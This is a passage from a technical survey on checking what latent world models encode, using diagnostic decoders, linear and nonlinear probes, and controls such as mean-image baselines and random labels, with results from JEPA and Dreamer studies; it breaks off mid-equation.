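The imagined images are still useful because the distance between latents does not show what went wrong. In one episode of TwoRooms, where an agent must pass through a doorway between two rooms, the mean squared error between predicted and actual latents was 0.101 after the first block of actions and at least 1.85 after the later ones. The later blocks were incomplete and padded, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The decoded images showed the imagined agent stuck at the dividing wall while the real one went through the doorway. Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure to a smooth predictor that crosses walls when it should not, but in these images the imagined agent fails to cross when it should. On Push-T, the latent error grew gradually from 0.009 to 0.074 over five action blocks, and the imagined T-shaped block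 stayed close to the real one.

DreamerV3's decoder trains together with the encoder, so its images fairly represent what the model learned to reconstruct. But training a JEPA with such a decoder in order to inspect it would change the model, because the reconstruction loss would push the encoder to retain the background. A diagnostic decoder avoids this problem. It can also be informative for a model that already has a decoder, especially if that decoder learned to reconstruct only part of the image.

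### Why uncertain objects look faint

Squared error has a simple consequence for what the decoder draws. For any decoder, the expected error splits into two parts:

$$
\mathbb E\,\lVert D(z) - o \rVert^2
= \mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert D(z) - \mathbb E[o \mid z] \bigr\rVert^2
+ \mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert o - \mathbb E[o \mid z] \bigr\rVert^2 .
$$

The last term does not depend on the decoder. The other term is zero when $D(z) = \mathbb E[o \mid z]$, so the best decoder outputs the average of all the images that could have produced the latent, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data.

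Suppose a white dot of $n$ pixels appears on the left or the right of a black image, equally often, and the latent does not encode which. With black as 0 and white as 1, the possible drawings have these errors:

| Drawing | Error if the dot is on the left | Error if it is on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full dot on the left | $0$ | $2n$ | $n$ |
| No dot | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Two half-bright dots | $n/2$ | $n/2$ | $n/2$ |

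In the best decoded image, the brightness at each location is the probability, given the latent, that the dot covers it. If the dot is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the best image has two half-bright dots, although no training image contains two dots. If the left side is 80% likely, the left dot has brightness 0.8 and the right dot 0.2.

The same calculation explains how an object can vanish. Suppose the small circle from NoisyShape, which covers 129 of 4,096 pixels, could be anywhere in the image. Away from the edges, each pixel has about a 3% chance of lying inside the circle, so the best drawing is a haze at 3% brightness, which most people would take for an empty image. If the latent encodes which quarter of the image contains the circle, the haze in that quarter brightens to about 13%. That is still easy to miss, even though the latent holds two bits about the circle's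 position. Stretching the contrast or subtracting the mean image would make the haze easier to see.

When a T-shaped block's rotation is uncertain, averaging its image over many angles about its centre gives a bright core with faint, smeared arms. The image can therefore show the block's position clearly but reveal little about its angle.

A decoder trained on absolute error draws the median of each pixel. If a dot is equally likely to be in any of three separate places, each of those pixels is dark two times out of three, so its median is dark and the dot disappears. A generative decoder that draws samples would put one sharp dot in one of the three places, and the uncertainty would show only across repeated samples. The sharpness of a decoded image therefore depends as much on the decoder's training loss as on the latent.

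An undertrained decoder also produces blur. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on frozen latents from LeWorldModel and one other JEPA. For each model and task, they reconstructed one held-out image at successive points in the decoder's training, and the reconstructions became steadily more accurate. Because the latents didn't change, the early blur must have come from the decoder. (LeWorldModel still failed most of their planning tests, and a later section discusses this mismatch between decoding and control.) A researcher who stops training too early may conclude that the latent lacks details that longer training would have recovered.

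### Objects that come from the training data

A decoder can also draw an object that the latent doesn't encode, most simply when the object never changes. In Push-T, the target has the same position in every image, so a decoder can learn to draw it perfectly from its weights alone. A clear outline of the target in a decoded image is therefore not evidence that the latent encodes it.

An object that changes can appear in the same way if it is correlated with something the latent encodes. For example, every training image with a beach might have its dot on the left, and every image with a forest might have its dot on the right. A latent that encodes only the background would then be enough for the decoder to draw a sharp dot in the correct place. The average of the possible images is not blurred, because the background determines the dot's position in the training data. If the encoder is then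 given a beach image with the dot on the right, the decoder will still draw the dot on the left.

This error is a particular risk when each episode has its own fixed background, which is also when the latent-prediction loss permits an encoder that ignores the dot. A flexible decoder can use the background to recognise each training episode and memorise roughly where the dot was in it. The images it decodes from training episodes will then show a dot, perhaps slightly smeared. The memorised positions don't help on a new episode with an unfamiliar background, so the error shows up only when the decoder is tested on new episodes.

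### Checking a decoded image

The first baseline for a decoder is the mean image, the average of all training images, which can be computed without a latent. Bansal and colleagues report this comparison for their decoders. The last column of the table below converts the decoder's error into the number of completely wrong pixels that would produce the same total error, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

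| Decoder and test images | Mean squared error | Error of the mean image | Improvement | Equivalent number of wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, held-out episodes | $5.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.93 \times 10^{-3}$ | 324 times | 0.3 |
| Push-T, held-out frames | $6.78 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.82 \times 10^{-3}$ | 7.1 times | 34 |
| Push-T, fresh frames | $1.28 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.73 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3.7 times | 64 |

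On TwoRooms, the average error amounts to less than a third of one wrong pixel out of 50,176. The error would be larger if the decoder regularly put the agent in the wrong place, so the latents must encode its position. Bansal and colleagues also report a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.9991, where 1 means identical images, and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 54.8 decibels. PSNR is $10 \log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, where MSE is the mean squared error. The error in the table corresponds to a PSNR of 52.2 decibels. The reported value is higher probably because they averaged PSNR over images instead of computing it from the average error.

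A decoder's PSNR is hard to interpret without a baseline. The mean image alone would score about 27 decibels on TwoRooms, while the Push-T decoder scores about 29 on fresh frames. The Push-T decoder still removes 73% of the mean image's error, and Bansal and colleagues consider it good enough to locate the block and the agent, but they warn against treating its blur as evidence about the world model.

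Their test images had no added distractors. With a video in the background, a decoder could draw the video well, leave out the agent and still improve on the baseline many times over. The error on the agent's own pixels is a better measure in this case. If $M$ is a mask with the value 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere, that error is

$$
\mathcal E_{\text{agent}} = \frac{1}{\lVert M \rVert_1}\,\bigl\lVert M \odot (D(z) - o) \bigr\rVert^2 ,
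$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lVert M \rVert_1$ is the number of agent pixels. Researchers should compute the mean image's error on the same pixels for comparison.

This measure ignores whatever the decoder draws elsewhere. In the left-or-right example, a decoder that draws two full dots would have no error on the true dot's pixels, although one of the dots is false. The measure would also count the false dot if it included the places where the agent could have been, or where the decoder has drawn something like it.

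Testing a decoder on unseen combinations of object and background helps show whether it draws objects from the latent or from patterns in its training data. The decoder might train on beaches with a dot on the left and forests with a dot on the right, along with enough other pairings to learn every position and background. The test then uses beaches with the dot on the right. If the decoder draws the dot correctly, it must have got the position from the latent, because the background would have suggested the left. A strict test uses only backgrounds and positions that are each familiar from training, so that a failure does not merely reflect unfamiliar pixels.

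Some environments generate new combinations automatically. Barbeau and colleagues built Kingdom, a grid world in which the positions of the characters, walls and water change every episode. A decoder cannot have memorized a new Kingdom layout, so reconstructing it accurately is better evidence than reconstructing a scene whose layout hardly varies. However, Barbeau and colleagues show only one example for each model and report no error over a larger set. Researchers can also build new combinations deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues did with composite images (see the section on editing latents and inputs).

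### Separate images of relevant and irrelevant content

Some models divide their latent into a relevant and an irrelevant part and decode an image from each. *AD3* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) does this for scenes in which a second robot of the same kind moves behind the controlled one. It has two recurrent state-space models. The first receives the agent's actions, and the second receives "implicit actions", which are codes describing the changes the agent did not cause. A separate network infers these codes from two successive images and the agent's action. The agent learns its behaviour from the first model alone.

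To find out whether the implicit actions were responsible for the separation, Wang and colleagues replaced them with three alternatives and decoded both parts again on two tasks, a running cheetah and a running walker:

| Action given to the irrelevant model | Image from the relevant latent | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit actions | Controlled robot | Successful |
| The second robot's true actions | Controlled robot | Successful |
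| The agent's actions | Little of the controlled robot | The two parts swapped roles |
| None | Most of the scene, including the second robot | Failed |

In the swapped case, the two robots appeared in different images, but the part labelled "relevant" contained little that the agent needed. Inspecting both images reveals this problem, which a researcher would miss by checking only that the robots were separated.

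Wang and colleagues also predicted images using the agent's actions from one recording and the implicit actions from another. In their example, the controlled robot moved as in the first recording and the robot behind it moved as in the second. Swapping the recordings' roles gave a similar result. Neither recording contained these combinations, so the images are better evidence than ordinary reconstructions that the codes separate the two robots' movements.

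The paired reconstructions are weaker evidence about what the relevant latent leaves out. AD3's two decoders train with the model and share the work of redrawing the scene. Schematically, a learned mask $m$ blends their images:

$$
\hat o_t = m \odot D^+(z_t^+) + (1 - m) \odot D^-(z_t^-).
$$

Where $m$ is 0, the image decoded from $z^+$ does not affect the result, so the relevant decoder can leave out the second robot even if $z^+$ encodes that robot's position exactly. The KL terms discourage storing the same information twice but do not prevent it. A more direct test would freeze the model and train a new decoder to reconstruct the complete scene from $z^+$ alone. If that decoder could draw the second robot on held-out episodes, the separation would be less complete than the original pictures suggest.

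Dreamer had the second-highest average return of the five methods on both tasks, even without any separation. It averaged 540 on the cheetah task and 330 on the walker task, compared with 653 and 435 for AD3. Wang and colleagues suggest that Dreamer did well because it at least kept all the information the agent could use.

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) presents MaskLAM, a latent action model, which learns from videos without recorded actions. One network infers a code for the change between two images, and another uses the code and the earlier image to predict the later one. The standard version has to predict the whole image, so its codes also describe moving backgrounds. MaskLAM instead uses the formula for $\mathcal E_{\text{agent}}$ above as a training loss, which computes the squared error only on the agent's pixels. An existing segmentation model identifies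 those pixels.

Errors outside the mask never affected MaskLAM's training, so what it draws there is uninformative. A missing background does not show that the code lacks information about it. Fechner and colleagues still give the networks the complete images so that the networks can detect objects the agent touches, and the code may also encode the background's motion.

The evidence for better codes comes from a linear probe that predicts the agent's true actions. On tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, the standard model's normalised error was 0.30 on clean scenes and 0.51 with distractions. MaskLAM, given exact masks from the simulator, had an error of about 0.21 in both cases, so the agent's actions were about as easy to recover with distractions as without. The probe did not test whether the background's motion could also be recovered. As with AD3, a decoder trained afterwards to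 draw whole images could test that.

### When a distractor disappears

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes LeWAM, a JEPA that also learns to infer past actions and choose new ones. LeWAM is an example of how much we can conclude when a distractor is missing from a decoded image. Hegde and colleagues trained it on 206 human demonstrations of Push-T with two painted distractors, a dot that follows a smooth looping curve and a bar that slides along the top edge. Neither responds to the agent's actions. In Lift, a task in which a robot arm picks up an object, the distractors were two wobbling grey boxes.

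They then froze LeWAM and trained a convolutional decoder on its latents. For each task, they decoded the latents of three real images and of a five-step rollout that used the recorded actions. In Push-T, the decoded block was consistently in the right position, but its rotation was blurred for both the real images and the rollout. The distractors were almost completely absent from the rollout. In Lift, the grey boxes were missing or drawn in the wrong place.

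The dynamics model cannot be the only cause of the blur, because the blur also appears in the real images. Either the encoder drops some information about rotation or the decoder fails to use it. Hegde and colleagues report neither the decoder's error nor a comparison with a mean image, so we cannot tell which from the pictures alone.

They believe that the decoder made up the misplaced boxes. This fits the data, since two boxes appear in every training scene and a decoder can learn to draw them without using the latent. But a latent that encoded the wrong position could produce the same picture. Moving only the boxes in the input would help distinguish the two explanations. If the drawn boxes stay where they were, the decoder is probably supplying them from its training data.

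The distractors disappear from the decoded Push-T images, and a linear probe gives further evidence that LeWAM's latents do not encode them. On held-out episodes, the probe explained none of the variation in the distractors' positions from LeWAM's latents. It explained 79% from the latents of a reconstruction-based model of similar size, so the positions were recoverable in principle. In Lift, the figures were 0% and 86%. Hegde and colleagues' version of LeWorldModel, whose encoder trained without the action losses, also scored zero for distractors on both tasks. This goes against the expectation that latent prediction favours objects with predictable motion, and it means that LeWAM's extra losses are not needed to explain the missing distractors.

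The decoder is a useful addition to the probe because it is nonlinear and could have recovered positions that a weighted sum misses. But it may also have left out positions that the latent encoded. Its squared-error loss gives little weight to a small dot or a thin bar, so a decoder with limited capacity or training would tend to draw the block and omit them. That explanation works less well for Lift, where the grey boxes are larger than the object the robot has to pick up. One could check this directly by appending the dot's true position to each latent and retraining the decoder. If the dot then appeared, the decoder would have been capable of drawing it, and its earlier absence would be stronger evidence that the latent did not encode it. If the dot was still missing, the original picture would be almost no evidence either way.

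Even when the distractor is convincingly absent from decoded images, it may still affect the latent in other ways. Suppose a coordinate that should hold the block's horizontal position $p$ instead holds $p + 0.1\,d$, where $d$ is the dot's position. If $p$ and $d$ vary independently and by the same amount, a linear probe on this coordinate explains only 1% of the variation in $d$, so a decoder would have almost no information for drawing the dot. Yet moving the dot by 100 pixels would shift the block's apparent position by 10 pixels, half of the 20-pixel tolerance that Bansal and colleagues use to count a Push-T trial as a success. An image decoded from a single latent would show a clean scene with a slightly misplaced block. Decoding a matched pair in which only the dot moves would reveal the shift. The decoded states of Shen and colleagues' model, discussed in the section on such comparisons,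 serve a similar purpose.

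## Training probes to read state variables from latents

A probe predicts a chosen variable directly, such as the dot's horizontal position, so its loss, unlike a decoder's squared error, does not depend on how many pixels an object covers. The probe's error is also in units that we can compare with the precision a task requires. Training a probe requires the variable's true values, which usually means working in a simulator.

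### Fitting a probe

As with a diagnostic decoder, researchers freeze the world model and collect latents from recorded images, but they store each latent $z_i$ with the simulator's value $s_i$ for the variable. A linear probe predicts $\hat s_i = w^\top z_i + b$, with the weights that minimise

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s_i - w^\top z_i - b\bigr)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2 .
$$

A ridge probe is a linear probe trained with the penalty $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$, which discourages large weights. For a category such as shape, the probe outputs a probability for each class. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

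A probe's score on the data used to fit it is almost no evidence that the latents encode the state. Even if the latents were pure noise, a linear probe with $d$ inputs and no regularization, fitted to $N$ independent samples, would be expected to explain $d/(N-1)$ of the variance in those samples. For the 1,536 numbers in DreamerV3's latent and 2,000 samples, that is 77%. As with decoders, researchers should test probes on whole episodes that were not used for fitting. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, fitted their probes on 1,600 simulated episodes and tested them on 800 others.

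A probe trained on encoded latents can also be applied to predicted latents. If it fails there, either the rollout has lost the variable or the predicted latents store it differently. Training a second probe on predicted latents helps distinguish these cases.

### What each score hides

For categories, the usual score is accuracy. If a gripper is open in 90% of frames, a probe that always answers "open" is 90% accurate, so the baseline is the share of the most common class. For continuous variables, researchers report the mean squared error (MSE), the coefficient of determination $R^2$ or Pearson's correlation $r$:

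$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2},
\qquad
r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(\hat s_i - \bar{\hat s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \sum_i (\hat s_i - \bar{\hat s})^2}} .
$$

MSE is hard to interpret without the variable's variance, which is the error from always guessing the mean. $R^2$ accounts for this variance, so it is 0 for guessing the mean, negative for anything worse than that, and 1 for perfect prediction. Pearson's $r$ ignores errors of scale and offset, so a probe that always places the dot 100 pixels too far right can still have $r = 1$.

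A probe's predictions can correlate strongly with the true state and still have a large error. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the block-pushing task Push-T. Linear probes for the agent's position reached $r = 0.977$ on DINO-WM's latents and 0.974 on LeWorldModel's, but the MSE was 1.888 for DINO-WM and 0.052 for LeWorldModel. Uninformative probes in the same study had MSEs near 1, which suggests that the labels had unit variance. If so, DINO-WM's probe did worse than guessing the mean, and the best correction of scale and offset would reduce its error to $1 - r^2$, or about 0.045. DINO-WM's latents therefore contained the position in nearly linear form, but the probe was miscalibrated on the test data.

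A probe can have a high $R^2$ and still be too inaccurate for the task. A coordinate spread evenly over 500 pixels has a standard deviation of 144 pixels, so an $R^2$ of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 32 pixels, more than the 20-pixel tolerance for success in Push-T. The same error would give a lower $R^2$ if the test episodes covered a narrower range of positions.

An average over variables can conceal the loss of one. Eight variables with $r = 0.99$ and a ninth with $r = 0$ average 0.88. The probes of Maes and colleagues on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target position show how much an average can leave out (yaw is rotation about the vertical axis):

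| Variable, linear probe ($r$) | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Position of the arm's tip | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| Gripper | 0.943 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Joint positions | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 |
| Joint velocities | 0.763 | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Yaw of the arm's tip | 0.828 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Cube orientation (quaternion) | 0.257 | 0.066 | 0.087 |
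| Cube yaw | 0.176 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Overall | 0.725 | 0.464 | 0.477 |

LeWorldModel's overall score of 0.477 is a poor measure of how well probes can read any single variable from its latents. They recover the cube's position almost exactly but its yaw hardly at all. This would be acceptable if only the target position mattered, but a serious defect if the cube had to fit into a slot. DINO-WM's overall score is much higher, although LeWorldModel has the higher correlation for the cube's position.

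### Probing changes of state

A planner compares the effects of actions, and the effect of one action is usually small compared with the range of positions in the data. A probe can therefore locate an agent accurately relative to the size of the room but fail to detect the movement from a single step. To address this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added probes in *Delta-JEPA* that predict the change in a variable, $\Delta s_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$, from the change in the latent, $\Delta z_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$. They sampled 20,000 pairs of successive images per task and split the data by trajectory.

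Suppose a linear state probe has error $\epsilon_t$ at time $t$, so that $w^\top z_t + b = s_t + \epsilon_t$. Subtracting successive predictions gives

$$
w^\top \Delta z_t = \Delta s_t + (\epsilon_{t+1} - \epsilon_t).
$$

In the two-room navigation task, the state probe on LeWorldModel had an error of 0.085, in units of the position's variance. If errors of that size varied independently from frame to frame, they would add 0.17 to the error in the change in position between frames. If a typical step were a tenth of the position's standard deviation, its variance would be 0.01, much smaller than that error. Errors that stay constant through an episode cancel, so a fixed background that shifts the decoded position by the same amount in every frame would increase the state probe's error but not the change probe's.

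Delta-JEPA trains its latents to make changes readable. It combines latent prediction with a network $D$ that infers the action from the latent difference:

$$
\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert D(z_{t+1} - z_t) - a_t\rVert^2 .
$$

The linear probes had these correlations on held-out trajectories:

| Variable | LeWorldModel, state | LeWorldModel, change | Delta-JEPA, state | Delta-JEPA, change |
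|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, agent position | 0.950 | 0.765 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Push-T, agent position | 0.991 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Push-T, block position | 0.979 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| Push-T, block angle | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.995 | 0.924 |

Delta-JEPA's advantage is largest for the agent's movement, which its second loss supervises almost directly. LeWorldModel scores higher on both kinds of probe for the block, which the agent moves only by touching it. This fits the earlier expectation that inverse dynamics favours what the action controls.

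Probes can also recover the change in a state variable when they cannot recover the variable itself. In the cube task, neither a linear probe nor an MLP could recover the yaw of the arm's tip from Delta-JEPA's latents ($r$ about $-0.07$ for both), but an MLP recovered the change in yaw from latent differences with $r = 0.910$. This is probably because the action determines the rotation, and training puts information about the action into the latent difference.

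Both studies probed LeWorldModel and PLDM on the cube task, but their results differed widely. For LeWorldModel, a linear probe's correlation with the cube's position was 0.997 in the study by Maes and colleagues and 0.765 in the later one by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. For PLDM, an MLP's correlation with the cube's yaw was 0.106 in the earlier study and 0.904 in the later one. The models trained for 10 epochs in the earlier study and 50 in the later one, and the samples of images also differed. A probe score therefore describes one trained model on one set of data, and scores from different papers are not comparable without a shared baseline. PLDM's 0.904 also indicates that the images show the cube's yaw, so a lack of that information in the images does not explain other models' low scores.

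### How powerful a probe should be

A failed linear probe does not show that information is absent. Suppose the latent stores a joint's angle $\theta$ as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and the angle varies evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. These two numbers determine the angle exactly. The best weighted sum of them nevertheless has

$$
R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\theta, \sin\theta)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)\operatorname{Var}(\sin\theta)} = \frac{1^2}{(\pi^2/3)(1/2)} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61 ,
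$$

because the angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ at a point where sine and cosine change smoothly. Probing for $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ instead removes the problem. In other cases the nonlinearity lies in the latent. On the two-room task, a linear probe on DINO-WM located the agent with $r = 0.824$ and an MLP with $r = 0.999$, as Maes and colleagues found.

The opposite risk is that a powerful probe computes the state variable itself and we wrongly credit the encoder. A large enough network can learn to find the dot in raw pixels. If the same network finds the dot from a latent, we know that the encoder preserved the dot's position, but not that it made the position easier to use than it was in the pixels.

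Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for linear probes on frozen models. Their reasoning concerns models that predict a physical state by adding an update to the current one. They derive an upper bound on the error of the best linear probe for the change in a physical quantity:

$$
\mathbb E\,\lvert W^* h_t - \Delta s_t\rvert^2 \;\le\; C_1\,\varepsilon + C_2\,K^2\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathcal O(\Delta t^4).
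$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal activation, $\varepsilon$ is the model's prediction error, $K$ measures how strongly the quantity curves as a function of the state $x$, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. If the model predicts well and the quantity is nearly linear in the state, a linear probe must succeed. But because this is only an upper bound, we cannot conclude from it that a probe will fail when the model predicts badly.

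Their main experiment used a transformer trained to predict orbits. Each method had to recover the gravitational force in 50 test sets whose physical parameters lay outside the training range:

| Method | Weights it changes in the model | Mean absolute percentage error | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | none | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on activations | none | 24.5 | 0.91 |
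| Separate linear probe for each time step | none | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| MLP probe on activations | none | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning | last layer | 45.3 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning | all | 81.5 | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning on data with only one value for the star's mass weakened the encoding of speed and radius that it was supposed to measure. In a supernova simulation, it instead made the original model's latents seem more informative than they were. That model predicted badly, and a linear probe's estimate of internal energy was off by 140% on average, about as bad as a probe on raw inputs. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, probably because the model learned internal energy from the labels during fine-tuning.

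These results are strong evidence against using fine-tuning to test what a model already encodes, but much weaker evidence against using MLP probes. Internò and colleagues count MLP probes among the invasive methods, although an MLP that reads frozen activations can't change them. On the orbits, the MLP probe had a slightly lower correlation than the linear probe but also a slightly lower percentage error. In the transformer's early layers, it did better than the linear probe because the physical information there was not yet encoded linearly.

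Defenders of nonlinear probes can reply that a probe cannot create information about a new episode. If it outputs a probability distribution $q(s \mid z)$, its average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the variable and the latent:

$$
I(s; z) \;\ge\; H(s) - \mathbb E\bigl[-\ln q(s \mid z)\bigr],
$$

where $H(s)$ is the variable's entropy. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so refusing to use one only makes the estimate worse. This is a good argument when the question is whether information is present. It can't tell us whether the encoder has organised that information, because the raw image contains at least as much.

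The appropriate probe also depends on what will use the latent. DreamerV3's actor is a neural network that can compute nonlinear functions of the latent, so a linear probe may underestimate the information the actor can use. A planner whose cost is the straight-line distance between latents has no such network, so the cost may reflect a position in a distorted way if only an MLP can extract it. To claim that a model has removed a distractor, researchers need the strongest probe they can train, because the latent may still encode the distractor nonlinearly when a linear probe fails to find it.

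### When a linear probe is guaranteed to work

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, for one idealised kind of world, training produces latents from which a linear probe can recover every variable. LeJEPA trains the latents of successive images to be similar, while a regulariser keeps the overall distribution of latents Gaussian. It does not use actions or a separate dynamics model.

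Let $s$ be the vector of the world's $N$ true variables and $h(s)$ the latent of the image that shows them. The theorem assumes that the variables are independent, that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, and that all of them change at the same rate:

$$
s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, I_N), \quad 0 < \rho < 1 .
$$

The latent must also have exactly $N$ dimensions and a standard Gaussian distribution. Under these conditions,

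$$
\mathbb E\,\lVert h(s') - h(s)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2(1-\rho)N ,
$$

and an encoder reaches the minimum only if $h(s) = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A linear probe with weights $Q^\top$ then recovers $s$ exactly. Single coordinates of the latent may still mix several variables. *DSReg* (2026) treats this as a weaker result than recovering each variable in its own coordinate, but the mixing does not hinder a linear probe.

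The proof rests on the fact that nonlinear features change faster. Because the latent's variance is fixed, minimising the distance between successive latents means maximising their correlation. Any function of Gaussian variables with unit variance splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with variance shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ that add up to 1. The part of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$ between successive steps, so the total is

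$$
w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho ,
$$

with equality only for a purely linear function. With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73.

Distracting backgrounds are likely to violate the assumption of equal rates. Suppose one number describes a slowly drifting background with $\rho = 0.99$, and the dot's position has $\rho = 0.9$. A polynomial of degree 10 in the background number has a correlation of $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, higher than the position's. If the regulariser only requires unit variance and zero covariance, as VICReg's does in the ideal case, a latent with ten dimensions minimises the loss by encoding ten functions of the background and nothing about the dot. A slowly changing background can therefore keep the position out of the latent even if it is not completely still.

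Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Within their class of worlds, which requires independent variables, stationary distributions and additive noise, every optimal encoder is linear only if the variables are Gaussian. A dot spread evenly over a square is not, so a perfectly trained encoder could still bend its position. For training that only approaches the optimum, they bound the error by

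$$
\mathbb E\,\lVert h(s) - Qs\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)},
$$

where $\delta$ is the excess loss and $\varepsilon$ now measures how far the latent's covariance is from the identity. The bound becomes weak when the world changes slowly. For two variables with $\rho = 0.99$ the minimum loss is 0.04, and an excess of 0.001 already allows an error of about 0.05.

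They tested the theory on images of a robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 for $\rho = 0.99$. When they used successive frames from a trained policy's episodes, the $R^2$ was 0.71 for one joint and $-0.03$ for the other. Pairing frames eight steps apart raised these to 0.80 and 0.78. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, including equal rates, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The score of $-0.03$ also doesn't show whether that joint's angle was missing from the latent or encoded nonlinearly.

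### Controls

A probe on raw pixels shows how much of the score needed no encoder at all. For a white dot of $n$ pixels on a black background, the horizontal position of its centre is

$$
p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\,o_i ,
$$

where $x_i$ is the horizontal coordinate of pixel $i$ and $o_i$ is its brightness. This is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear probe on the raw image can be perfect, and a perfect score on a latent is no evidence that the encoder learned anything. With a video in the background, the same sum also picks up thousands of irrelevant pixels. A latent that still supports a good linear probe must then have separated the dot from the video to some degree. In the abstract simulations of Klindt and colleagues, linear probes on the raw observations already had an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.78, compared with more than 0.999 for the best encoders.

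Probing an untrained encoder with the same architecture shows how much state information the latents carry without training. Tan and colleagues trained models on recordings from a real robot and probed them for the force at its wrist. A model that received the force as an input and also had to predict it scored an $R^2$ of 0.88, but the untrained version scored 0.91, so the high score can't be credited to training. A model that received the force but predicted only future latents scored $-0.16$, so training had made the force unreadable to the probe.

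A low score may also mean that the observations never contained the variable. Tan and colleagues address this in PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. They trained a recurrent network on the raw observations as a reference. In periods dominated by contact, the network recovered drag with an $R^2$ of 0.41, while a linear probe on the latents of their most complete model reached 0.12. When the object glided freely, the reference was almost perfect, so most of the difficulty during contact came from the observations. They caution that the remaining gap does not prove that the latent discarded drag, because they compared a linear probe with a nonlinear network.

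Random labels test the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this control for language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, trained the probe on these labels too, and computed

$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.
$$

A probe that does well on arbitrary labels is flexible enough to have memorised the real ones. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as MLPs on the real labels and had a larger gap between their accuracy on real and arbitrary labels. To run this check in the dot world, one could divide the square into 100 cells, give each cell one of four labels at random, and train the probe to predict the label of the dot's cell.

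Critics dispute what this control measures. In the dot example, a probe can learn the random cell labels only if the latent encodes position, so high accuracy on the control task partly reflects what the latent encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real labels, although other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The study therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, takes low selectivity as a sign that the result is inconclusive, which is safer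 than treating it as proof that the latent lacks the variable.

Shuffling all the labels is a simpler check on the procedure. On held-out episodes, a probe trained on shuffled labels should have an $R^2$ of about zero or less. A clearly positive value points to a leak between the training and test data.

Learning curves plot the probe's held-out error against the number of labelled examples, so they show how much data the probe needs, which a single error score doesn't. If the probe needs a few hundred examples with the trained encoder but many thousands with the untrained one, training has made the variable easier to read, even if both curves end at the same error. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses a related score, the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the representation. A curve that is still falling at the last point is a sign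 that the probe needed more data. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues on the cube task, an MLP probe on LeWorldModel's latents predicted joint velocities with an MSE of 4.765, compared with 1.262 for a linear probe. An MLP can approximate any linear probe, so its larger error must come from overfitting or poor training.

### When a distractor predicts the answer

None of these controls reliably catches the error that matters most under distraction. Suppose the agent's position $p$ and a distractor's position $d$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The latent encodes $d$ perfectly and $p$ not at all. The best linear prediction of the agent's position is $\hat p = 0.8\,d$, and

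$$
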